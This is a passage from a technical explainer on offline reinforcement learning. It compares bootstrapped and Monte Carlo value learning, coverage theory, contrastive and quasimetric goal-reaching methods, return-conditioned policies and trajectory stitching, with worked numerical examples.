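The researchers then trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, which had been good enough for the active agent to learn from. This removed the passive agent's overestimation relative to the active agent but closed only a small part of the gap in scores. They concluded that bootstrapping had an "amplifying, rather than causal role".

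In a stricter test, the researchers froze a trained agent that already played well, made a passive copy with identical weights, and trained the copy on data from the frozen agent. The copy's scores collapsed in all but the easiest games. They collapsed just as badly with SARSA targets, which estimate the frozen agent's own value without taking a maximum.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in an appendix that removed bootstrapping and trained the copy on Monte Carlo returns. The error on the observed returns fell as expected, but the copy's play still collapsed completely. A copy that started from fresh weights never did better than random play.

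The dose example suggests why. Monte Carlo regression would give the low and medium doses their correct values, and it would not pass the value of 8 back to the first visit. But the network would still have to extrapolate to the high dose, and a policy that picks the highest value would still prescribe it. In the Atari data, the frozen agent nearly always took its preferred action, so the data contained little information about the others. A small overestimate of one of them was enough to change the copy's behavior and take it into unfamiliar states.

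Other tests also suggest that the data and the network contribute to the gap between the agents. The passive agent did better when the active agent made more random moves. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. It also disappeared when the passive agent trained only the last layer of its network and shared the other layers with the active agent.

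These results show that Monte Carlo targets alone don't make it safe to choose the action with the highest estimate. None of these agents used a constraint like BCQ's or a penalty like CQL's, so bootstrapping could still be harmful when a method controls the choice of actions.

### How well must the data cover other policies?

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would reach a state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the data. If a pair makes up 20% of the policy's steps and 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. The mean squared error from such pairs can then be up to 20 times as large over the policy's steps as over the data. The concentrability coefficient C, which Munos introduced in 2003, is the largest such ratio over all states, actions and policies.

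Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, the form of Q-learning that trains in rounds with fixed targets. The number of transitions it needs is of the order of

C ln(|F|/δ) / [ε²(1 − γ)⁴]

Here |F| is the number of candidate value functions, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and ε is the acceptable loss of return as a fraction of the largest possible value. The amount of data required doubles when C doubles, and grows by a factor of 10,000 when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

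C depends on every policy, including bad ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between a good action and a bad one. If 99% of the data show the good action, learning to choose it should be easy, but C is 100 because of the policy that always chooses the bad one. Restricting the learner to policies near the data avoids this problem. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on how well the data cover the allowed policies, plus a term for the return lost if the best policy isn't among them.

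In some environments, no dataset gives good coverage. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different endpoint, and one endpoint gives slightly more reward than the rest. With two actions and 30 steps, there are about a billion endpoints, so a dataset spread evenly across them has only about a billionth of its data at each one. Coverage can be much better when many observations correspond to a few underlying situations. For a game with 25 locations and four actions, there is a data distribution with a C of 100, however many different images the game shows of each location.

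### Why it isn't enough to represent the true values

Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration also requires the set of candidate functions to be complete: if the learner computes exact targets from any candidate, some candidate in the set must fit them exactly. Completeness is a much stronger condition than realizability, which requires the set to contain the true values.

The two-state example that diverged shows the difference. Its estimates, w and 2w, are exactly right when w is zero. But at γ = 0.99, any other w gives both states a target of 1.98w, and no function in the set gives the two states equal nonzero values, so the set isn't complete. Adding functions doesn't necessarily help, because the set must then also contain the targets each new function produces.

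Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and realizability aren't enough for efficient offline learning. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a related result for values that are weighted sums of d features. Even if such sums can represent every policy's value and the data cover all the features equally, a learner may need about (d/2)ᴴ samples to evaluate a policy over H steps.

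In their example, each step has d/2 ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the data. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2), so if the ordinary states have the same value, the special state's value must be √(d/2) times as large. One action takes every ordinary state to the special state of the next step. An error in that special state's value therefore carries over to the values of all the ordinary states one step earlier, and the resulting error in that earlier step's special state is √(d/2) times as large.

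With d = 8, the error doubles at each step, so it grows about a million-fold over 20 steps. Only the final rewards contain information about the policy's value, and they are like coin tosses. The policy is worth 0 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has a bias of about one in a million. Any algorithm needs about a trillion tosses to tell these cases apart, whether or not it bootstraps.

Those data cover all the features but not all the states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture for data that also cover every reachable state and action. They constructed problems with two actions, two candidate value functions and a C of at most 16, in which the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, choosing between the two functions takes at least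 on the order of a million samples.

The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations that leave the learner uncertain about where its actions lead. The result holds even for three-step tasks, so a long horizon isn't the cause. Foster and colleagues also proved a version for data from real policies, where the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the horizon.

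These are worst cases, and real problems may have structure that makes them easier. Wang and colleagues show that a learner can succeed if the data stay close to what the target policy would produce. Their bound on the squared error includes a factor for the mismatch at each step, and these factors multiply, so small differences compound. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 117, and a factor of 1.5 grows to about 640 million.

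### Reweighting complete returns

Wang and colleagues point out that the learner would avoid the exponential growth if it could collect complete returns from the policy it wants to evaluate. Offline, it has returns only from the behavior policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each return by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for every action in the trajectory:

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/β(a_H|s_H)]

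Here β(a|s) is again the behavior policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The average weighted return is correct if the behavior policy has some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. But the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the first, only about one in a million 20-step trajectories has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a million.

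Smaller differences between the policies also compound. Suppose the target policy takes the first action 60% of the time instead of 50%. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and 330 million after 500. The learner then needs roughly that many times as much data as it would need from the target policy itself. One-step TD avoids these long products of weights by estimating the next state's value, but its accuracy then depends on how well its function approximation generalizes to the target policy's actions.

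A small amount of new data can help. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) considers a company that has a large log from old policies and can test a new one only briefly. The method uses data from that test to train a model of an existing value predictor's errors. It then groups states with similar predicted errors and uses the large log to calculate a correction for each group.

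The error model learns the value error when trained on Monte Carlo targets, and the Bellman residual when trained on TD targets. A state's value error depends on its own residual and those of later states, so Morimura's bound for TD training includes a factor for how well the logged data covers later states and an incompleteness term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². More accurate residual estimates don't remove the incompleteness term.

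The bound for Monte Carlo training has neither, but it assumes that the error model is accurate on the states in the log, which may differ from those in the small sample. Morimura's experiments used TD training, and the corrections made the original predictor more accurate in every environment tested.

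## How can values be learned without bootstrapping, and what do they then measure?

Most methods that avoid bootstrapping fit a prediction directly to what happened after each recorded action, without importance sampling. This keeps errors from spreading through the targets. But most of these methods measure how well the behavior policy did, which may be of little use for estimating how well a better policy could do.

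### Regression on observed returns

The simplest loss is the average over the dataset of

[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ]²

where Gₜ is the recorded return. The mean minimizes squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, Q(s, a) becomes the average return that followed action a in state s. This is the behavior policy's value.

In the hospital example, return regression assigns the first-visit treatment a value of 4.8, the average result under the recorded doctors. A policy that picks the better recorded dose on the second visit gets 6.4 from the same treatment. Choosing actions this way, by the behavior policy's values, is called one step of policy improvement.

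One step of policy improvement may not be enough. Suppose another first-visit treatment always gives a total return of 5.5. Choosing by the regression estimates would favor it over the treatment valued at 4.8, even though that treatment is worth 6.4 when the medium dose follows. The estimate of 4.8 is exactly right for the doctors in the records, who rarely gave the medium dose.

Return regression and SARSA can also learn different values when the data come from several policies. Suppose one policy always enters a hall by the left door and then collects a reward of 1, while another enters by the right door and collects nothing. Return regression values the left door at 1 and the right door at 0, even if the choice of door does not affect what an agent can do in the hall. With equal amounts of data from each policy and no discounting, SARSA values the hall, and therefore both doors, at 0.5.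 SARSA evaluates a single policy that chooses actions in each state in the same proportions as the data, whereas return regression values each door by the returns of the policy that used it.

### Regression on observed distances

In goal-conditioned learning, any state that a trajectory visits can serve as a goal for the states before it, so the data need no rewards. This is called hindsight relabeling. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, describe a Monte Carlo loss that uses it:

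[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, sⱼ) − γʲ⁻ⁱ]²

Here sⱼ is a state that the same trajectory reached j − i steps later. At γ = 0.99, a goal reached ten steps later gives a target of 0.904.

Park and colleagues note that this loss is biased if the environment or the behavior policy is random. One reason is hindsight bias, which arises because the loss covers only goals that the trajectory reached. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a detour to a goal. The shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise traps the robot for good, while the detour always takes ten steps. The true values are 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for the shortcut and 0.904 for the detour. But a trajectory that ends in the trap never contains the goal, so the regression uses only the successes and values the shortcut at 0.99. More data won't help, because the loss leaves out every new failure as well.

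Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias. In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that a goal taken from later in a trajectory depends on which next state happened to occur. A one-step target for the relabeled shortcut would also use only transitions in which the shortcut worked. To correct for this, they draw some goals from the whole dataset, so that transitions into the trap count too, and give a relabeled goal less weight if the observed next state made that goal easier to reach than the action's average outcome would have.

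### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning also takes goals from observed futures, but treats the problem as classification. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random.

For each recorded pair (s, a), the positive example is a state from later in the same trajectory. The learner chooses how many steps ahead to look at random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ for k steps. The probability that the positive example is a particular state g is then

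p(g|s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₜ₊ₖ = g | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is also the Q-value when the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ at every step it spends at g. The negative example comes from the future of a randomly chosen pair, so it is g with the overall probability p(g).

The network gives each combination a score f(s, a, g), usually the inner product of one learned vector for (s, a) and another for g. Training maximizes the average of

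log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log[1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))]

where g⁺ is the positive example, g⁻ is the negative one, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the probability the classifier gives to "positive". The best score follows in three steps:

1. For a fixed (s, a), the state g is the positive example with probability p(g|s, a) and the negative one with probability p(g). Its score therefore contributes p(g|s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log[1 − σ(f)] to the average.
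2. The derivative of this expression with respect to f is p(g|s, a)[1 − σ(f)] − p(g)σ(f). At the maximum it is zero, so σ(f)/[1 − σ(f)] = p(g|s, a)/p(g).
3. The left side equals eᶠ. Taking logarithms gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g|s, a) / p(g)]

Suppose a goal makes up 1% of all sampled future states, but 4% of those that follow one action and 0.5% of those that follow another. The best scores for the two actions are log(4%/1%) = 1.39 and log(0.5%/1%) = −0.69. Both ratios have the same denominator, the goal's overall probability p(g), so the scores rank the actions correctly and the learner doesn't need to know p(g). Scores for different goals can't be compared this way, because a rare goal can have a high score even when the agent seldom reaches it.

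Contrastive learning correctly scores the shortcut below the detour. A trajectory that ends in the trap still supplies positive examples, but most of them are the trap itself, so the goal appears less often among the positive examples for the shortcut. If the robot stays at the goal once it arrives, p(g|s, a) is 0.495 for the shortcut and 0.904 for the detour, and the detour's score is higher by 0.60.

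### Whose value does the classifier learn?

The positive examples come from the behavior policy, so the classifier learns that policy's chance of reaching each goal. If the behavior policy pursued different goals at different times, the score averages over them. Suppose a robot's operators sent it to a left bin in half the trajectories and to a right bin in the other half, and both tasks begin with the same grasp. After the grasp, the robot reaches the right bin in about half the trajectories, although it might always arrive when sent there.

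Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training a policy on exact scores approximates one step of policy improvement on a fixed dataset. Further steps need new data. The proof requires the learner to discard any trajectory whose probability under the goal it was pursuing differs by more than a fraction ε from its probability under the goal it reached. The new policy's value can then fall by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). These values can't exceed 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.5%. Discarding trajectories could hurt performance in practice, so they left this step out of their main experiments.

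A contrastive loss can be used with bootstrapping, as in C-learning, an earlier method that trains the same kind of classifier with TD updates. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action can still pick one that isn't in the data, so for offline data Eysenbach and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

Another difficulty is that a single action may hardly change the chance of reaching a distant goal. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the classifier a sequence of actions, typically three. The optimum has the same form, but it measures the value of taking the whole sequence and then following the behavior policy. Longer sequences give the classifier more information about the goal, which helped most on noisy data.

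The scores can also mislead if the behavior policy used information that the learner lacks. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside lava, where anyone who moves forward in an unfavorable wind is pushed into the lava. The demonstrator can sense the wind and moves only when it is safe. Moving forward almost always leads to the goal in the recordings, so the classifier gives it a high score. A learner that can't sense the wind would move forward in any wind and often fall in. Bootstrapping would not help, because the recorded one-step transitions leave out the same accidents.

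### Successor features fitted to observed futures

The successor features that Penedones and colleagues used to reduce leakage can also serve as a general way to learn values. If x(s) is the list of chosen features, the learner fits a prediction m(s, a) to the observed sum

x(sₜ) + γx(sₜ₊₁) + γ²x(sₜ₊₂) + …

With a squared loss, the optimal prediction m(s, a) is the expected sum under the behavior policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then applying the same weights to the prediction gives the value Q(s, a) = w · m(s, a).

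For example, suppose one feature records whether a delivery robot is at its charger, another records whether it is blocking a corridor, and their predicted sums after some action are 3 and 5. If the reward is 1 for each step at the charger and the penalty is 0.2 for each step blocking the corridor, the action's value is 3 − 1 = 2. If the penalty later rises to 1, the value becomes 3 − 5 = −2, with no further training. But both values assume that the robot keeps behaving as it did in the recorded data. A robot that avoided the corridor in response to the larger penalty might do much better than −2.

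If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, m(s, a) lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Multiplying these numbers by 1 − γ gives p(g|s, a), so the contrastive classifier estimates the same quantity in another form. Many methods learn such predictions with TD, which reintroduces bootstrapping.

### Policies conditioned on an outcome

A learner can also skip the value function and train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the outcome. The loss is

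−log π(aₜ|sₜ, z)

where z is the return that followed or a state that the trajectory later reached. When it is time to act, the user supplies a high return or a desired goal as z. *Decision Transformer*, which appeared in 2021, made this approach popular. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) gives the reasoning behind it: an action that led to a mediocre return is a perfect example of how to obtain a mediocre return.

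The optimum is the behavior policy's own mix of actions among the cases with outcome z. If the outcome is simply success or failure, Bayes' rule gives

π₊(a|s) = β(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where β is the behavior policy, and Q and V are its probabilities of success. A value function is therefore implicit in the policy, and it is again the behavior policy's.

Suppose two actions succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the behavior policy chooses them equally often, so it succeeds 40% of the time. The better action accounts for 75% of the successes. Imitating the successes raises the success rate to 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, whereas choosing the action with the higher Q-value would give 60%.

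*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating successes exactly never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. The relative improvement at a state is at least the variance of the actions' Q-values divided by the square of their mean. In this example that is 0.04/0.16 = 25%, which matches the rise from 40% to 50%. The policy hardly changes when the actions have similar success rates. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always taking the better action.

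### A gamble that pays off half the time

Russo's guarantee assumes that success is the true objective. Problems arise when the learner selects trajectories with high returns and those returns depend partly on luck.

Suppose an agent can either gamble, winning 10 half the time and losing 10 otherwise, or play safe and always receive 4. The gamble is worth 0 on average. The behavior policy picks each option half the time, so its average return is 2. The table shows what the learner does with unlimited data.

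| What the learner does | Chance of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates all the data | 50% | 2 |
| Imitates returns of at least 4 | 33% | 2.7 |
| Imitates returns of exactly 4 | 0% | 4 |
| Imitates returns of exactly 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Fits average returns and takes the best action | 0% | 4 |

Asking the policy for the highest return gives the worst result, because every trajectory that earned 10 was a gamble that won. The policy can copy the decision to gamble but cannot reproduce the luck. The mistake comes from selecting trajectories by their outcome. Return regression also avoids bootstrapping, but it values the gamble correctly because it averages the wins with the losses.

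A moderate threshold does better than imitating everything. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 actions. Raising the threshold helps at first because it better separates good actions from bad ones. Beyond a certain point, a higher threshold favors actions with volatile returns, and the average return falls below that of the behavior policy.

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits a return into the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. A winning gamble's return of 10 splits into 2 − 2 + 10: the behavior policy's average is 2, the decision to gamble lowers the expected return by 2, and the win adds 10. A losing gamble's return of −10 splits into 2 − 2 − 10, with the same −2 for the decision because it was equally bad.

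*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a policy conditioned on an outcome will reliably achieve it if and only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the environment's transition probabilities. Here, knowing the return does change them, because a gamble wins 50% of the time overall but 100% of the time among trajectories with a return of 10. Final states often fail this condition too, so goal-conditioned policies can make the same mistake.

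Their method, ESPER, first groups trajectories so that a trajectory's group doesn't help predict how chance events turned out. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the example, the groups would be the gambles and the safe plays, with averages of 0 and 4, and a request for a return of 4 would produce safe play. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that groups learned this way can still contain information about chance events. It also cites counterexamples in which outcome-conditioned learning diverges in random environments when the agent keeps collecting new data. Avoiding bootstrapping therefore doesn't guarantee stability.

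### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

All the methods so far learn about a route from trajectories that followed it. Quasimetric methods can also learn about routes that no trajectory followed, because their networks can only represent distances with

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any intermediate state w. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies this triangle inequality, is never negative and is zero from a state to itself, but may differ between the two directions, as it does when climbing and descending a hill.

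*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows that the lowest possible cost of reaching each goal always has this form, but the behavior policy's cost may not. For example, the policy might take one step from A to B and one from B to C, but ten steps when its goal is to get from A to C.

Their method, QRL, maximizes the average distance between randomly chosen states while keeping d(s, s′) no greater than the cost of each recorded step from s to s′. Suppose one trajectory goes from A to B to C to D, another goes directly from B to D, and every step costs 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to D can be at most 3 along the first trajectory, and at most 2 along the route that switches to the second trajectory at B. Maximizing the distance raises it to the lower limit, 2. The loss contains no target for the distance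 from A to D, because the step costs limit longer distances through the structure of the network.

With exact optimization and enough data, QRL recovers the optimal value of every goal. In practice, small constraint violations add up along a route. If each step's learned distance can exceed its true length of 1 by 0.001, a 1,000-step route can have a learned distance of 1,001. This stretches all distances by nearly the same factor, so it does little to change which route looks shortest. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a fraction of state pairs, and its bound on that fraction grows with the average distance, so the constraints must be much tighter for long routes.

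QRL assumes that the environment is deterministic, so one recorded success on the robot's risky shortcut limits the distance to the goal to at most 1, no matter how many failures are recorded. QRL therefore makes the same mistake as distance regression.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, obtain a distance that works under random dynamics from contrastive scores. The scores themselves don't give a distance of zero from a state to itself, so the method subtracts the score for reaching g from s from the score for returning to g from g. The overall probability p(g) cancels, leaving

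d(s, g) = log [p(g|g) / p(g|s)]

This distance treats a risk of failure as a delay. If the robot can stay at the goal, p(g|g) is 1, and at γ = 0.99 the shortcut gets the same distance as a route that reliably takes 70 steps, while the detour gets the distance of a 10-step route. Fitting the distance needs no bootstrapped target, but the fit starts from the behavior policy's chances of reaching each goal. The triangle inequality then lets the network combine parts of different trajectories.

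### A quasimetric method that still bootstraps

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) aims to learn the optimal distance under random dynamics. Its method, TMD, keeps the contrastive loss and the triangle inequality and adds two constraints.

The first constraint sets the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a) to zero for every action a. The triangle inequality then gives d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action, so the distance from a state can't exceed the distance after its best action. Q-learning gets the same effect by taking a maximum over actions.

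The second constraint fits the distance after an action to the distances from the next states:

exp[−d((s, a), g)] ← γ × average of exp[−d(s′, g)]

This is a bootstrapped target because the right side contains the network's own estimate for the next state. The constraint is needed to average over random next states, which the triangle inequality can't do. Like SARSA, it takes no maximum over next actions.

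If the data cover every state and action, repeatedly applying these constraints to exact distances leads to the optimal distance. With less coverage, errors at unseen actions can spread again. In a state s, TMD applies the first constraint to actions taken from other states in the training batch, and some of these may never appear in the data for s. If the network underestimates the distance to the goal after such an action, the triangle inequality can lower the estimated distance from s as well.

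In a maze with random teleporters, removing either constraint or the contrastive loss reduced TMD's success rate, and removing the contrastive loss reduced it most. The bootstrapped part improved the estimates, but it worked best alongside a direct fit to observed futures. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) drop the contrastive loss and bootstrap from states further along the trajectory. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behavior policy when values are stored in a table and every action is covered.

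### The methods side by side

Q-learning differs from Monte Carlo methods both in bootstrapping and in taking a maximum over actions. SARSA helps to separate these two effects because it bootstraps but never needs a value for an unseen action. If one policy collected the data, SARSA and return regression estimate the same value, so the difference between them comes from bootstrapping. The difference between SARSA and Q-learning comes from the maximum over actions.

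In the table, "similar states only" means that information passes between trajectories only to the extent that the network generalizes from one state to another.

| Method | Own estimate in the target? | Whose value? | Does information cross between trajectories? | Whole trajectories needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return regression | No | Behavior policy's | Similar states only | Yes, from each state to the end |
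| Distance regression | No | Behavior policy's, counting only goals it reached | Similar states only | No, segments from state to goal |
| Contrastive learning | No | Behavior policy's, averaged over its goals | Similar states only | No, but it needs states well into the future |
| Successor features, fitted to observed sums | No | Behavior policy's, for any weighting of the features | Similar states only | Yes, or until discounting makes the rest negligible |
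| Outcome-conditioned policy | No | No explicit value; imitates the behavior policy given the outcome | Similar states only | Yes for returns; segments for goals |
| QRL | No | Optimal, if the environment is deterministic | Yes, through the triangle inequality | No, single steps |
| Contrastive distance with a quasimetric network | No | Behavior policy's at first; the triangle inequality can shorten routes | Yes, through the triangle inequality | No, but it needs states well into the future |
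| TMD | Yes, in one of its constraints | Optimal, if the data cover every state and action | Yes, through the triangle inequality and shared next states | No, but it needs states well into the future |
| SARSA | Yes | Behavior policy's | Yes, at shared states | No, single steps plus the next action |
| Q-learning | Yes | Optimal, if the data cover every state and action | Yes, at shared states | No, single steps |

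## Does avoiding bootstrapping prevent the combination of experiences?

Stitching means combining parts of different trajectories into a route that no single trajectory followed. Researchers have long regarded it as a strength of bootstrapping that Monte Carlo methods lack. The difference is easy to demonstrate when the learner stores values in a table, but less clear with neural networks, which can also connect trajectories by generalizing between similar states. QRL also stitches explicitly without bootstrapped targets, by combining recorded steps through the triangle inequality.

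### Two trajectories that cross

Suppose a dataset contains three trajectories, and there is no discounting:

- One starts at A, moves to W, turns left and ends with a reward of 0.
- One starts at B, moves to W, turns right and ends with a reward of 1.
- One starts at A and takes an exit, which ends the episode with a small reward.

The best route from A goes to W and then right, but no trajectory followed it. Monte Carlo, SARSA and Q-learning all learn that turning right at W is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0. An agent using any of these methods will therefore turn right at W, so it finds the reward unless it takes the exit first.

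| Method | Value of moving from A to W | Choice at A if the exit pays 0.3 | Choice at A if the exit pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0 | Exit | Exit |
| SARSA, averaging over the actions recorded at W | 0.5 | Move to W | Exit |
| Q-learning | 1 | Move to W | Move to W |

Monte Carlo uses the only return that followed the move from A to W. SARSA's value is calculated as if the agent will turn left half the time, which is how often it turned left in the data overall. If SARSA's target used only the next action in the same trajectory, the value would be 0, because the agent turned left in the trajectory from A.

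*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use "stitching" for several abilities. One is connecting states that never appear in the same trajectory, which raises the value from 0 to 0.5 here. The paper credits both SARSA and Q-learning with it. Another is evaluating policies other than the behavior policy and improving on them repeatedly. This raises the value from 0.5 to 1, and only Q-learning can do it. Bootstrapping can also make better use of a good route that is rare in the data, by rebuilding it from pieces of other trajectories.

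Q-learning with a table can stitch two trajectories together only if both pass through exactly the same state. If a robot crosses at 2.00 meters in one trajectory and at 2.01 meters in the other, the table has a separate entry for each position. Q-learning then gives the move from A a value of 0, just as Monte Carlo does.

### Asking for a return that the data lack

Policies conditioned on a return have the same difficulty. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyze how well such a policy can do with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, its average return falls short of the requested return by at most

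ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here α is the behavior policy's lowest chance, from any starting state, of obtaining the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome. The bound also assumes that the requested return falls by the amount of each reward as the agent receives it.

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If α is 0.01, the bound rises to 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10. In a fully deterministic task, ε is zero and the policy achieves the requested return exactly, provided the behavior policy sometimes achieves it from every starting state. Requesting the best possible return then produces an optimal policy.

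In the crossing example, α is zero for a return of 1 at A, because no trajectory from A earned that much. A user could request a return of 0 at A, which leads to W, and then request 1 from there, but only if they already knew the route. This would also fail with a Decision Transformer, which conditions on the whole history, because no trajectory that reached W from A earned 1.

Even when the best return is possible under the behavior policy, it may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, a good action earns a reward of 1, but the behavior policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, a good action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. Moderate returns are therefore more common in the worse branch, and only a return above H/2, where H is the number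 of steps, shows that a trajectory took the better one. Over 20 steps, fewer than one trajectory in ten billion has such a return. Q-learning only needs examples of each transition.

A neural network might still combine parts of different trajectories without bootstrapping, by generalizing to returns it has never seen. To test this, the researchers simulated a point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Some trajectories led upward from the start, and others led from the left side to the goal. RvS, which trains a simple feedforward network to predict actions from outcomes, did almost as well as bootstrapped methods, while the Decision Transformer failed.

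The researchers then added trajectories that led from the start to the right, and RvS did no better than imitating the trajectories with the highest returns. Its earlier success had come from copying the usual behavior at the start, which happened to lead toward the useful trajectories. TD3+BC, one of the two bootstrapped methods, also performed poorly with the added trajectories.

A learned model of the environment offers another way to connect trajectories. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with return-conditioned learning, so stitching doesn't depend on the completeness condition that fitted Q-iteration needs.

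### Why more data may not help

Suppose one policy always goes from A to W and turns left, and another always goes from B to W and turns right. However many trajectories we collect from these two policies, none will go from A to the reward on the right. But a policy that imitates the combined data would turn right at W half the time, so half of its attempts from A would reach the reward.

Ghugare and colleagues use a five-state example of this shape to define stitching as a form of generalization. The training pairs are the starting points and goals that occur together in the recorded trajectories, and the test pairs are those that the imitating policy would connect. Standard guarantees for supervised learning assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover a starting point and goal that never occur together in training.

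Most test pairs in the popular D4RL maze datasets already appear in the training trajectories, so a high score there doesn't require stitching. In new datasets built for six mazes to test stitching, each behavior policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. RvS and the Decision Transformer both had difficulty reaching goals in other regions. Training the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data hardly helped, and adding layers made no difference.

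Some apparent stitching was accidental. In a test with five states, three of ten Decision Transformers reached a goal never paired with their starting state. They had learned to take the same action from that state whatever the goal, and that action happened to be correct. When the data was changed so that the right action depended on the goal, all ten failed.

They then added the missing pairs without bootstrapping. Suppose a training example shows the move from A with W as its goal. Their method finds another trajectory that passes near W, such as the one from B, and replaces the goal with a later state from that trajectory. The policy then learns that moving from A to W is also a step toward the reward. This improved RvS on five of the six mazes and on all four image-based tasks. Across the experiments, success rates rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

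The method needs a measure of which states are close together. Simple distance between observations worked surprisingly well even with images, but a poor measure could connect states on opposite sides of a wall.

### What if trajectories never meet?

An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room rarely passes through the same point twice. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, use this comparison to question the classical argument. In a large state space, TD can't rely on shared states either. It has to give similar values to similar states, and a Monte Carlo critic might benefit from the same generalization. They distinguish three kinds of test:

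| Kind of test | What training contains | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| No stitching | Complete routes from starts to goals | Follow a new route of the same type |
| Exact stitching | Routes from s to w and from w to g | Get from s to g |
| Generalized stitching | Routes from s to w and from a different state w′ to g, with no shared waypoint | Get from s to g |

The environment is a square grid in which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. It has no walls, and the agent can always undo a move. The number of possible arrangements grows from 560 for three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid to over a million for eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid.

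The researchers compared five agents. DQN and the C-learning classifier each had two versions, one with TD targets and one with Monte Carlo targets. The fifth agent was contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses Monte Carlo sampling. All five chose actions directly from their critics' estimates, so differences between separate policy networks couldn't affect the results.

Half of DQN's relabeled goals came from later in the same trajectory, and half were chosen at random. The random goals matter for stitching because a TD update can connect A to the reward in the crossing example only if training pairs the move from A with the rewarded goal.

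#### Moving boxes to the opposite corner

The exact-stitching test used a 6 × 6 grid divided into quarters. During training, all the boxes started in one quarter and the agent had to move them to an adjacent quarter. During testing, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves from training.

With one box, DQN with TD targets succeeded almost every time in both training and testing. The two Monte Carlo agents tested, contrastive learning and C-learning, did much worse on the diagonal task than on the training task. With more boxes, only DQN still succeeded at a meaningful rate on the diagonal task, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes.

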